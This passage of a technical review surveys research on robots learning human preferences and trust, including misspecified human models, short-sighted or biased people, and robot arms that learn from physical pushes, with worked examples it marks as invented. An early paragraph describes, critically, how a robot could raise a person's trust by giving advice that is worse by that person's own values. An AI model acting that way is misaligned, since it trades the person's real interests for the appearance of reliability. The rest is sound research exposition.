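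The example shows a problem with the first part of this argument. A robot that always recommended going straight in would give advice that turned out well at 70% of sites, so trust would drift towards 0.7. But the cautious person would lose 2.85 units per site instead of 0.5. The robot would have gained trust by giving advice that was worse by that person's own values. Explaining to the person why the vehicle was a sensible precaution might be a better remedy. Bhat and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations usually made robots seem more trustworthy.

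The argument about the team's task is harder to dismiss, since an overly cautious soldier might run out of time and leave buildings unsearched. But the experiments can't test it, because they score performance by the participant's own stated priorities. A test would need a measure of success that is independent of those priorities, so that both the person and the robot could be wrong about it. A later case covers the related question of when a robot should follow a person's orders and when it should follow its own estimate of what they want.

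### Priorities that change, and attitudes to risk

The adaptive learner assumes that the person has one health weight for the whole mission. In the University of Michigan's press release, Bhat says the next step is to remove this assumption. A person with little time left might start taking more risks to finish. If the robot fits a single weight to choices from the whole mission, its estimate may be too low for the beginning and too high for the end.

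Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Learning State Dependence of Reward Weights on Trust*, took this step in a simulation. They learned how the weights depend on the situation from a study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay. A robot with these changing weights achieved better trust and team performance than one with constant weights, especially when the mission covered a wider range of situations. The researchers set the risk levels to bring out a difference between the robots, and they describe the result as a starting point for a study with human participants.

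A robot can also confuse what someone values with how they judge risk. Suppose a person with a health weight of 0.7 sends the vehicle when the drone reports a 20% threat. By the threshold above, this person should wait until the threat passes 43%. They may be reacting to a 20% chance as if it were much larger. A robot that models people as judging probabilities accurately would conclude that the person's health weight is at least 0.83, or that the choice was a mistake.

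Smith and Zhang (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive Theory of Mind*, address this with cumulative prospect theory, an account of decisions in which people overweight small probabilities and feel losses more strongly than gains. In their simulations, an agent that inferred its partner's sensitivity to risk coordinated better and followed the partner's risk preferences more closely than one that assumed a rational partner.

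A study in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) tested the opposite case, a robot that has a model of risk attitudes but assumes the wrong one. The researchers paired simulated and human partners with robots that either judged their attitude to risk correctly or got it backwards. With both kinds of partner, the wrong assumption reduced the team's reward and the number of tasks it completed. It also led teams with a cautious person to take more risks and teams with a bold person to take fewer. Unlike the participants in the search task, these people could not maintain the team's performance when the robot was wrong about them.

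### Mistaking deference for preference

The belief update includes a trust term because people sometimes follow advice they would not have chosen themselves. *Adjust for Trust* (2025), on AI-assisted decision-making, starts from the hypothesis that people with high trust are more likely to accept wrong recommendations. A robot that misjudges its partner's trust will also misinterpret why its partner accepts such recommendations. The rest of this subsection applies Bhat and colleagues' formulas to an invented case, and its calculations are not from a published source.

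Suppose the robot is choosing between two possible health weights for its partner and keeps recommending the armoured vehicle. A cautious partner would choose the vehicle unaided with a probability of 0.9, and a hasty partner with a probability of 0.1. If trust is 0.8, the probabilities of accepting the recommendation are:

- cautious: 0.8 + 0.2 · 0.9 = 0.98
- hasty: 0.8 + 0.2 · 0.1 = 0.82

Each acceptance multiplies the odds in favour of the cautious weight by 0.98/0.82, or about 1.2. Ten acceptances make the odds about 6 to 1. If the robot wrongly believes that trust is 0.2, it calculates probabilities of 0.92 and 0.28 instead. Each acceptance then multiplies the odds by about 3.3, and ten make them about 147,000 to 1, because the robot mistakes its partner's deference for a preference for caution.

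Each rejection, by contrast, divides the odds by 9 whatever the robot believes about trust, because the factor (1 − t) appears in the probability of rejection for both weights and cancels out. After the ten acceptances, a robot with the correct trust estimate would need only one rejection to start favouring the hasty weight, while the robot with the wrong estimate would need six.

More evidence can make the error worse. A hasty partner with a trust of 0.8 accepts the vehicle 82% of the time, or about 33 acceptances and 7 rejections over 40 sites. From this record, a robot with the correct trust estimate would favour the hasty weight by about 13,000 to 1, but one that assumed a trust of 0.2 would favour the cautious weight by about 23 billion to 1.

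The robot's recommendations help sustain this mistake. An adaptive learner that believes its partner is cautious recommends the vehicle wherever the two weights call for different actions, so it keeps collecting the kind of evidence that it misinterprets. If the robot had instead recommended the vehicle at half the sites and going straight in at the other half, the hasty partner would have accepted almost every recommendation to go straight in. The robot would then, on average, have come to favour the hasty weight strongly, even with the wrong trust estimate.

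If the robot instead overestimates trust, it can learn almost nothing on average. For example, a cautious partner with a trust of 0.2 accepts the vehicle 92% of the time. A robot that assumes a trust of 0.8 gives each acceptance little weight but counts every rejection in full, so the frequent acceptances and rare rejections nearly cancel out.

The real task was easier for the robot than this example, because its advice varied with the threat level, trust could change, and students reported their trust after every site. A home robot could not reasonably ask its owner for 40 such reports in half an hour. The trust estimate also depends on the estimated health weight, because the robot uses that weight to judge whether the person would regard its advice as a success. An error in one estimate can therefore affect the other.

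The experiments also give some reason to doubt that a trust rating measures how often a person defers. In the second experiment, students rated their trust in the adaptive learner at 0.65 on average. Taken literally, the human model implies that they simply deferred at about 26 of the 40 sites. But Bhat and colleagues explain the level performance by saying that students mostly made their own decisions. If so, many of the acceptances that the model attributes to trust were real evidence of what the students wanted, and the robot gave them too little weight.

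Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) state in *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration* that a robot can learn a person's real preference in this way only if the person keeps acting in ways that distinguish it from the alternatives. A person who chooses too randomly fails to do this, and so does a person who accepts every recommendation, since they would accept no matter what they wanted. In the proposed method, the simulated person tracks what the robot seems to believe and chooses actions that will correct it. In the search task, this would mean rejecting the vehicle to correct the robot once it seemed too sure that its partner was cautious. A partner who trusts the robot has little reason to check whether it has become too sure.

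## Small errors about how people act, large errors about what they want

The search robot could mistake deference for preference because its human model included a wrong estimate of trust. No human model is exact, so Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* how accurate one has to be. If tiny errors about how people act could cause huge errors about what they want, better human models would offer little protection. They found that this can happen, but that a plausible assumption about people rules it out.

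### A bias in exactly the wrong place

Hong and colleagues studied a robot that picks the reward parameters θ that make the observed actions most probable. They measured the error in the robot's model of the human using KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and otherwise shows how much one differs from the other.

The first result applies to any task with continuous actions, such as steering angles, and to any demonstrations and any human model. A person could act almost exactly as the model predicts, in every situation and for every reward, and still have a true reward far from the robot's estimate. The squared error would be more than half the largest possible. Each observed action would be the one this person was most likely to take, so the error doesn't come from unlikely actions.

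The proof constructs such a person. In the simplest case, the person picks a number between 0 and 1. People with θ near 0 prefer low numbers, and people with θ near 1 prefer high ones. This person's θ is close to 0, but a quirk makes people with that θ a billion times more drawn to a tiny window around one number close to 1. If the window is narrow enough, the quirk hardly changes their overall behaviour. The robot sees the person make a single choice, which is that number, and concludes that θ is close to 1.

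If the window is one trillionth wide, this person would choose an action inside it about once in 1,700 choices (a figure not from the paper), so the "most likely" action is one they almost never take. Hong and colleagues consider this case improbable in practice because the bias has to sit exactly where the robot's data happen to fall, but the theorem still rules out a guarantee that covers every possible person.

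### When the errors stay in proportion

To get a guarantee, Hong and colleagues make an assumption about how behaviour responds to reward. Roughly, if an action becomes less attractive as a reward parameter rises, raising the parameter further must not make it attractive again. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets even better. Formally, as θ changes, the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards at a rate of at least c, for both the person and the model. Then, on average over data sets,

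‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · D

θ̃ is the robot's estimate of the reward, and θ* is the true reward. D is the KL divergence between what the person does and what the model predicts for someone with the true reward, averaged over the situations the person visits.

The bound on the squared error is proportional to D, so a designer has to cut D to a quarter to halve the guaranteed distance from the true parameters. The bound is also weak when c is small, as it is for behaviour that hardly varies. In the room with the rug, the model predicts that an owner with a rug penalty of 3 goes round 98.2% of the time. If habit raises this to 99.9%, the robot infers a penalty of about 4.5. For an owner just as likely to take either route, a shift of the same size, from 50% to 51.7%, changes the inferred penalty only from 1 to 1.03. The error of 1.5 does no harm in the original room, but if the way round grows to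 12 steps, the robot goes round even though crossing the rug would be 2 units better.

Ordinary tasks can violate the assumption too. Hong and colleagues give an example of a small grid in which going up is the best move when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6. They also assume that the data determine a single θ, but behaviour often fits more than one.

The paper bounds D for two common biases. A person may misjudge how the world responds to their actions, or may care less about later rewards than the robot assumes. In both cases the bound on D grows in proportion to the bias, but the constants are very large. With five actions, a largest reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, as in the paper's grid tests, the formula for the first bias allows D to reach 75,000 times the error in the transition probabilities, by this report's calculation. Experiments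 are therefore a better guide to errors of realistic size.

### Tests with simulated and human pilots

In the grid tests, a simulated person on an 8-by-4 map could head for a goal worth 3 or stop at a waypoint worth 1. The map contained lava, and each move had a 30% chance of going in an unintended direction. The robot had to estimate the goal's value within a range of 1 to 4. Some simulated people underestimated the chance of slipping and headed for the goal too readily, while others were short-sighted and favoured the waypoint. On all three maps, a small D went with a small reward error, and the reward error grew less than proportionally as D rose.

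Hong and colleagues then used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The robot inferred the unknown parameter, the pad's horizontal position (between 0 and 1), from data sets of 10,000 observations. Simulated pilots who misjudged their engines or were still learning to fly produced the same pattern.

For the test with human data, 10 people played the game, and the researchers trained a program to imitate their pooled play. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The robot's model of the human was a mixture of a near-optimal pilot and this imitation. As the imitation's share of the mixture rose, D and the reward error both fell. There was no sign that a small remaining error in the model led to a very poor estimate of the reward.

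This supports the optimistic result, but the test made improving the model easier than it is in practice. The researchers already had the right answer and mixed it into the model, so every change moved the model towards it. The reward also had only one unknown number. Hong and colleagues warn that a designer who relies on the bound where its assumption fails could get a catastrophically wrong reward without knowing it.

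### Which errors leave the reward intact

In a stricter analysis, Skalse and Abate ask which errors in the human model still lead to a reward equivalent to the true one, given unlimited data. Their weaker standard of equivalence requires the two rewards to have the same best policies, and their stronger one requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

The noisily rational model tolerates many errors under the weaker standard, as long as the person takes every action some of the time and the best actions most often. Under the stronger standard, it tolerates only a wrong rationality coefficient. A model that assumes perfect choices tolerates no error under either standard.

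A wrong coefficient does so little harm because noisily rational choices depend only on the product of the coefficient and the reward, as *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. If a person is half as consistent as the robot assumes, the robot infers rewards that are all half their true size, and halving every reward changes no decision. But the robot can make this adjustment only if it can rescale the whole reward. In the room with the rug, the penalty for a step is fixed at 1. If the owner's coefficient is 0.5 and the robot assumes 1, the robot infers a rug penalty of 2 when the true penalty is 3. It would then cross the rug in a room where the way round takes nine steps, for a regret of 1.

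None of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of how actions change the world. For the discount factor γ, the trouble comes from changes to the reward that leave behaviour as it was. Suppose each place has an arbitrary number Φ, and every step from place s to place s′ earns an extra

γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

When discounted by the same γ over a long path, these extras cancel out except for a constant, so no observation can rule them out. But if the robot inferred the reward with γ at 0.99 and the true factor is 0.98, planning with the true factor leaves a remainder of 0.01 · Φ(s′) at every step. If Φ is 1,000 for the kitchen, each step that ends there adds 10 units of false reward.

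Hong and colleagues' bound covers a wrong discount factor because they assume that only one θ fits the data. A robot whose reward function contains only time and rug steps cannot wrongly infer a kitchen bonus. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards can remove such counterexamples. Still, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) reports that a very wide class of human models cannot guarantee accurate inference even when the errors in the discount factor, the dynamics or the observed behaviour are arbitrarily small. A designer who wants a guarantee therefore has to limit what the robot assumes the person might value, and those limits can be wrong. The robot arm in the next case, for example, cannot represent the reason for a correction.

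### A short-sighted person read as far-sighted

The noisily rational model fails even the weaker standard when a person's most frequent action isn't their best one, as is often the case with short-sighted people. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) describes a simulated person on a small grid with one reward at the top and another at the bottom. The person plans no more than four steps ahead, so they see only the bottom reward and head for it even if the top one is worth far more. A noisily rational person would do this only if the bottom reward was not much smaller. A robot that assumes the person is noisily rational therefore concludes that they value the top reward little more than the bottom one, even though they never planned far enough ahead to see it.

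Chan and colleagues simulated this bias and several others, including optimism, loss aversion and an exaggerated sense of control. They used simulations because nobody knows a real person's reward function, so an estimate of it can't be checked. When the robot wrongly assumed the person was noisily rational, its inference could be so poor that it would have done better to ignore the person's behaviour and keep its prior.

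If the robot knows about the bias, the same short-sightedness can help it. In a driving simulation, a car had to merge into a lane between two slower cars, and the robot had to work out which of four weights the driver placed on speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever their weight. Drivers who planned three or five steps ahead swung off the road to overtake when they cared enough about speed, and merged normally otherwise. The robot knew the planning horizon in each case. Chan and colleagues scored it by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true weight. The last column converts their averages into probabilities and is not from the paper:

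| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Equivalent probability of the true weight |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% |
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% |

Random guessing among four weights is right 25% of the time, so the robot learned almost nothing from the most far-sighted drivers. Chan and colleagues also prove that noisy choices can reveal a reward that perfect choices do not reveal at all. This fits the earlier navigation experiment, in which regret was lowest when the robot expected some noise.

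These gains require a precise model of the bias, but a rough model can still prevent much of the harm. In many of the simulations, a robot that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. Even a robot that mistook one kind of short-sightedness for another did better than one that ignored short-sightedness.

A robot can also make the reverse mistake of overlooking that a person is thinking ahead. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a task with three states, in which the second gives a reward of −1 and leads to the third, which gives a reward of M. The second state is worth reaching only because it leads to the third. If the robot mistakes each state's long-run value for its immediate reward, it treats the second state as good in itself and stays there. It then receives −1 at every step, however large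 M is, while the best policy has a positive average reward.

### Options the person never had

A robot can also learn the wrong reward from a person who chooses well, if it misjudges which options they considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice. The robot assumes that the shopper compared it with a cheaper packet with more peanuts on the same shelf, and infers a liking for flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

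The error is in the denominator of the noisily rational formula, which adds up all the options the person could have taken, including any they didn't notice. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a shopper who loves flashy packaging would choose the expensive packet 90% of the time after seeing both, and a bargain hunter would choose it 10% of the time. Each time the shopper buys the expensive packet, the robot multiplies the odds that they love flashy packaging by 9, so even odds become 729 to 1 after three purchases. But if the shopper noticed only the expensive packet each time, they would have bought it whatever they valued, and the odds should not have changed.

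Freedman and colleagues sorted errors about a person's options by whether the robot's assumed set was too small, too large or partly overlapping with the real one, and by whether the best option was open to the person. They tested each class in 24 simulated cases with a robot crossing grids that contained lava. They measured regret against a robot that knew the person's real options, so regret could be negative if the mistake helped. Median regret was 0 in every class, but one class had a mean of 2.059 and a maximum of 24.7. In the two most similar classes, the means were −0.001 and 0.228, and no case exceeded 1.7.

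In the worst class, only the robot's set contains the best option, and the person has some options unknown to the robot. For example, a person who can choose only between two bad routes takes the one with slightly less lava. The robot compares this route with alternatives that are all shorter and cross less lava. The person appears to have picked the worst route available, so the robot concludes that the person prefers long routes and lava.

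If the person does something the robot's model rules out, the robot can at least detect that the model is wrong and fall back on a safe policy. For less obvious errors, Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a larger set of options, which makes their worst class of error less likely. When the person could choose the best option, the robot tended to be underconfident if the set was too large and overconfident if it was too small. But a larger set would not have helped with the peanuts, because the robot's mistake was to include a packet the shopper hadn't seen. Whether to assume a larger set depends on whether the person is more likely to have options missing from the robot's model or to overlook options that are in it.

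### False beliefs about the robot

People who judge a robot's behaviour may be wrong about what the robot can do. Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, imagine a robot vacuum cleaner that gets stuck on hardwood and so avoids the living room. An owner who doesn't know this may give it a low rating for skipping the room. If the robot assumes the owner understands its limits, it will misread the low rating as a preference.

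One method infers a person's reward weights together with the person's beliefs about the robot. In a test on a grid, simulated people wrongly believed that the up and down commands were reversed. The method learned rewards that were 12.2 units from the true ones. Two methods that ignored the false belief were off by 23.3 and 26.7 units and reversed the pattern of the rewards. A person with this belief rates an "up" command by what lies below, so a robot that ignores the belief credits the rating to the wrong end of the map.

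In one study, people rated a robot that fetched coffee in the rain and could use an umbrella to stay dry, at the risk of spilling the coffee. One group rated a humanoid robot and the other a wheeled one, with 12 valid responses in each group. The humanoid was less likely to spill, but its group expected more spills (3.58 against 2.92 on a 5-point scale). That group also cared more about the robot getting wet (3.67 against 2.83). The method that allowed for false beliefs recovered this difference in preferences, while the version that assumed correct beliefs found the opposite. The groups were small, and the only measure of true preference was one survey question. Still, the study shows that a robot's appearance can be enough to give people false beliefs about it, and that a robot that assumes those beliefs are correct can learn the wrong preferences from their ratings.

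### Why behaviour alone cannot settle the matter

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that a robot cannot learn the human model and the reward together from behaviour alone without further assumptions. A designer therefore cannot use this approach to avoid the trouble that assumptions cause. The paper represents a person as a reward function R and a planner p that turns any reward function into behaviour. The robot sees only the behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, so behaviour alone rules out no reward function. Whatever policy the robot then follows, its regret is at least half the worst possible for some reward function.

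The usual remedy in such cases is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann show why this fails by constructing three simple explanations that fit any behaviour:

- The person wants nothing and acts this way regardless.
- The person wants exactly to take each action they take, and always picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person wants the reverse, and always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

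All three explanations are about as simple as any explanation of the same behaviour can be. Any sensible explanation also has a mirror image of similar complexity, in which both the reward and the planner change sign. An owner who walks round the rug might be a competent person who dislikes treading on it, or someone who loves treading on it but always acts against their own preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that the explanation people would accept is more complex than these three, because human biases are numerous and intricate.

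Knowing exactly what the person does in each situation doesn't resolve this, but a normative assumption can help. This is an assumption about what people want or what counts as a mistake, and the robot cannot deduce it from observation. Assuming that people usually choose better options more often is enough to rule out the perverse owner. Gong and Zhang point out that their method escapes the impossibility result because it fixes how people turn beliefs and rewards into ratings. The method still needs prior assumptions to choose among the combinations of beliefs and rewards that fit the data.

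### More data and a narrower wrong belief

A robot that keeps a probability distribution over reward functions is safer than one that keeps a single estimate only while the distribution is wide enough to include the true reward. If the robot's model of the person is wrong, more data can remove that protection. In a hypothetical case, a person walks to a nearby café every day, and the robot considers whether they like a distant café much better or like both equally. Its model gives each visit to the near café a probability of 0.1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. Each visit therefore multiplies the odds in favour of equal liking by 5, and ten visits take them from even odds to almost 10 million to 1. If the person actually prefers the distant café but plans only as far as the next corner, the robot is now almost certain, wrongly, that they like both equally.

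The error also disables the safeguard from the office game, where the robot asks a question when the answer might change its plan. Here, the robot assigns almost no value to asking about the distant café. A robot that mistakes ordinary actions for signals can become overconfident in the same way, as a later case shows.

If the robot's own actions determine what it observes, it may also never collect the evidence that would correct it. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) proves this for a simple learner that chooses between two actions and has two models of the world, both wrong. The learner draws a model at random from its current belief and acts as if that model were true. When the best action under each model produces results that fit that model better than the other, the learner eventually becomes certain of one of them, and chance early on determines which. The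 paper applies this to a firm that settles on one pricing rule forever, possibly the wrong one. A robot that fetches coffee from the near café and takes its owner's acceptance as approval could get stuck in a similar way, though the paper's result is not about inferring rewards from people.

One defence is to have the robot spread its belief over several models of the person. Suppose the robot with the two cafés had given a 5% prior probability to the person being short-sighted, in which case they would go to the near café 90% of the time whichever they preferred. If the two preferences started at even odds, the robot would still give the distant café a 49% chance of being the favourite after ten visits, so it would have a reason to ask. This works only because short-sightedness was on the robot's list of possible explanations. If the person avoided the distant café because they wrongly believed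 it had closed, and no explanation on the list predicted the visits equally well, the robot's confidence would have grown as before.

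## A robot arm corrected by hand for a reason it cannot represent

The robot with the two cafés had no explanation on its list for how its owner chose. A robot's reward function can also lack a term for something its owner wants. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) studies this problem with a robot arm that carries a cup near a person. Suppose the person pushes the arm away because it comes too close to her. If the reward function has no term for distance from people, the robot may conclude that she wants the cup closer to the table.

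### How a push changes the reward weights

Most robot arms that work near people treat a push as a disturbance. Under impedance control, the most common method, the arm gives way like a spring and returns to its planned path when the person lets go. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues argue in *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) that people often push a robot on purpose, because it is doing the task wrong. Such a push is evidence about the reward, and the robot can use it to improve the rest of the task.

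The reward is again a weighted sum. Roboticists call each consideration in the sum a feature, such as the cup's height, its tilt or its distance from a laptop. The robot turns a push into new weights in four steps:

1. It plans the path with the highest reward under its current weights.
2. When the person pushes, it estimates the path they want by moving the pushed point and bending the neighbouring parts of the path to follow. The start and the end stay where they were.
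3. It adds up each feature along the planned path and along the corrected one.
4. It shifts the weights towards the difference and plans a new path.

With w for the weights and Φ for the feature totals, the update is

w′ = w + α · (Φ(corrected path) − Φ(planned path))

The number α sets how far one push can move the weights. Losey and colleagues derive the rule from a noisily rational model of the person. The new weights are those that maximise

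w′ · (Φ(corrected path) − Φ(planned path)) − ‖w′ − w‖² / 2α

The first term is how much higher the corrected path scores than the planned one, and the second is a penalty for moving far from the old weights. Bobu and colleagues use the same rule but write it in terms of costs, so they subtract the difference instead of adding it.

The push changes the reward as well as the path, so it also affects other parts of the task. A robot that learns to stay close to one table will also stay close to the next. In a user study by Losey and colleagues, participants corrected an arm that carried a cup at the wrong angle, too high, or over a laptop. They spent less time and effort pushing when the arm learned from them than when it used impedance control.

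The method keeps only a point estimate, the most probable weights. In a simulation with two possible weights, Losey and colleagues compared it with a robot that kept a full belief. When the simulated person behaved as the robot's model assumed, the normalised regret was 0.62 for the point estimate and 0.55 for the belief. This difference was small compared with the gap between either robot and one that did not learn. But the true weight was always one of the two, so the simulation did not test what happens when no available weight is right.

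People also change features by accident. Someone who pulls a cup down towards the table may pull it towards themselves too. Losey and colleagues therefore tested a version that updates only the feature that changed most. A clumsy simulated person had to correct this robot at 3.56 time steps on average, compared with 5.24 for one that updated every feature. This helps if the robot measures the feature the person meant to change. If it doesn't, the robot updates whichever measured feature changed most as a side effect.

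### A push that spoils a correct weight

The following example uses invented numbers and does not come from a published source. A robot carries a cup across a table, and its reward depends on two things: staying low and not straying from the most direct route, which runs 4 decimetres above the table. For a path at height h, in decimetres, the reward is

−w · h − (4 − h)² / 4

The best height is therefore 4 − 2w. The weight w starts at 0.5, the value the person wants, so the cup travels 30 cm above the table. Her only complaint is that the cup passes too close to her body, and the robot doesn't measure that distance.

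She pushes the arm away from her. Her hand also presses down a little, and the corrected path is 8 cm lower than the planned one. Height is the only feature in which the robot can see a difference. With α at 0.5, the weight rises to 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.8 = 0.9, and the robot plans a new path at 22 cm. That path passes just as close to her body, so she pushes again in the same way. The last column of the table gives the reward she loses because the cup is too low:

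| Pushes | Weight on staying low | Planned height | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 30 cm | 0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 22 cm | 0.16 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 14 cm | 0.64 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 6 cm | 1.44 |

Each push leaves the original problem unsolved and makes a new one worse. If she then lifts the cup to correct this, the weight comes back down, but the next push away from her body will raise it again. Bobu and colleagues observed a similar pattern on a real arm that could represent only height. When a person tried to straighten a tilted cup, the weight on height and the arm both swung back and forth.

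Keeping a full belief over w would not have prevented this, just as it did not help when the owner went round the rug to water a plant. Bobu and colleagues point out that such methods try to identify which of the available reward functions is correct, without checking whether any of them is.

### Checking whether any reward explains the push

In their remedy, Bobu and colleagues assume that people don't waste effort. If the person had wanted the cup lower, she could have pressed straight down. Most of her push went sideways, which suggests she wanted something else.

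The robot first computes u*, the smallest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount. It then compares the effort of u* with that of the actual push u:

β̂ = k / (2 · (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here k is the number of directions in which the person can push, and β̂ is an estimate of the rationality coefficient in the noisily rational model. Designers usually fix that coefficient in advance, but here the robot estimates it from each push. A longer follow-up, *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), calls this estimate situational confidence. It is high when the known features account for the push and low when they leave much of the effort unexplained.

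Suppose the person with the cup pushes with 10 units of force away from her body and 3 units down, when only the 3 units down were needed to lower the cup. With two directions, β̂ is 2 / (2 · (109 − 9)), or 0.01. Someone who really wanted the cup lower might press down with 3 units and accidentally push sideways with 1, which gives 2 / (2 · (10 − 9)), or 1. The second push gives a hundred times as much confidence as the first, although both lower the cup by the same amount.

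The robot needs examples to decide which values of β̂ count as low. Bobu and colleagues told people what to correct, recorded their pushes, and fitted one distribution of β̂ to pushes about known features and another to pushes about missing ones. The robot uses these distributions and Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that a new push concerns something it can represent. It makes this estimate separately for each feature, because people tend to change several at once.

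Finally, the robot scales down the update:

w′ = w + α · p · (Φ(corrected path) − Φ(planned path))

The factor p lies between 0 and 1. It combines the probability from β̂ with how well the observed change in features fits each of two explanations, a meaningful correction or random noise around the planned path. The robot learns as before if p is 1 and keeps its old weights if p is 0. With p at 0.05 in the example, the first push raises the weight only from 0.5 to 0.52, and the cup drops by 4 mm instead of 8 cm.

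Reducing the update is only one response to low confidence. The longer paper suggests that a robot sharing a task with a person, such as carrying an object together, could stop and ask what the person means. A robot working on its own near a person could ignore the push and continue its task. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac similarly expect a robot to lose situational confidence, and typically not act, when it sees actions that are unlikely under every goal it considers.

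### Tests on a real arm

Bobu and colleagues first asked 12 people to push a seven-jointed arm once per run as it carried a cup. Each push was meant to change the cup's distance from the table, its distance from the person or its angle. The arm did not learn during these runs. Afterwards, the researchers calculated what β̂ would have been for robots that knew different subsets of these features. β̂ was significantly higher when the robot knew the feature the person was correcting (p = 0.0017), and close to zero when it didn't. Pushes meant to correct a missing feature still changed the known features noticeably, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned something false.

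In the main study, 12 participants aged 18 to 30 corrected the arm while it learned. Ten of them had a technical background, and none had used this robot before. In two tasks the arm carried the cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each kind of mistake, the robot could represent the relevant feature in one task but not in the other. Every participant worked with both a robot that always made the full update and one that scaled its updates by situational confidence, but none were told how either worked. Before each task, the researchers showed them the path to teach.

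When the robot lacked the relevant feature, the cautious method had significantly lower regret, measured as the difference in features between the desired path and the actual one (p = 0.001). Its weights also fluctuated less. When the robot had the feature, neither measure differed significantly between the methods. The study had only 12 participants, so caution may have worsened performance in this case by an amount too small to detect.

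Participants also reported less unintended learning with the cautious robot (p = 0.0046), but they rated the two robots about the same on completing the task as wanted and understanding how to do it. Both results are consistent with the remedy's design. A robot that ignores a push to correct the cup's angle avoids learning the wrong thing about height, but it doesn't learn to hold the cup upright either. The person has to keep correcting the angle by hand, much as with an ordinary impedance-controlled arm.

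### Missing reasons that look like known ones

The check works only if the person's real reason affects their behavior in a way that the known features can't explain. The longer paper tests this with demonstrations, in which people guided the arm along a whole path. The robot considered three features: efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. It kept a joint belief over 19 combinations of weights and nine levels of confidence. The researchers fixed the overall size of the weights so the confidence levels were comparable.

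When 12 people demonstrated how to avoid the laptop, ten of the demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the correct weights. When people kept the cup away from their own bodies, a goal the robot couldn't represent, its confidence was low for every combination of weights. But when the researchers moved the starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also stayed well away from the laptop. From such a path, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. Other participants ignored the laptop when choosing a route, and the robot's confidence stayed low. After all 12 demonstrations, its confidence was still low overall, though it slightly favored the laptop as the explanation.

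A push could mislead the robot in the same way, though Bobu and colleagues did not test this case with pushes. Suppose the person presses the cup straight down because it blocks her view of a screen. This is the most efficient way to lower the cup, so her push equals u* and the formula gives unlimited confidence. The robot makes a full update and carries the cup low across the whole table, even where it would not have blocked her view.

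Adding more features to the robot's reward function doesn't necessarily solve this. The real reason is less likely to be missing, but if it is, one of the many known features is more likely to fit the correction by coincidence. Bobu and colleagues call this a fundamental problem with detecting misspecification, and say the robot needs more varied input until no single wrong reward can explain all of it. The person with the cup could provide this by correcting the arm on both sides of the table, but she would first have to know that the robot had misunderstood her.

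The check can also reject input that the robot should have learned from. In another test, people demonstrated how to keep the cup close to the table. The robot's formula added up the distance to the table along the whole path, so the ideal demonstration went straight down and then along the tabletop. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which the robot treated as noise. It couldn't clearly identify the right weights from one demonstration, but it could from all 12 combined. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the robot can't tell from low confidence whether it is missing a feature or has the wrong model of how people choose, as in the previous case. A person who reaches awkwardly across the table to lower the cup might push mostly sideways, and the robot would ignore a correction it could have used.

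### Teaching the robot a new feature

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the robot asks for help when its confidence that it has understood a correction falls below a threshold. The person then provides feature traces, which are short movements from a place where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach distance from a laptop, for example, the person holds the arm above the laptop and moves it outwards until it is far enough away.

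The robot trains a small neural network to give every position of the arm a feature value φ between 0 and 1. Along each trace, earlier positions should have higher values than later ones. Because people's hands are unsteady, the method allows for mistakes by using the noisily rational model again:

P(s has more of the feature than s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

The training also pushes the starting points of all traces towards the same value, and does the same for the end points. A few traces are enough to provide a lot of data. A trace of 39 positions, the average length in the experiments, contains 741 pairs, so ten such traces would yield about 7,500 comparisons, including those between start points and between end points. The robot then adds the new feature to its reward function with a weight of zero and updates that weight using the push it couldn't explain before. In the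 cup example, the push away from the person would now raise the weight on distance from her body.

Bobu and colleagues compared this approach with a neural network that learned the reward from full demonstrations and could also use the known features. In three tasks, each with one missing feature, the reward learned from traces was closer to the true reward at every amount of data tested, even though the network received more data points.

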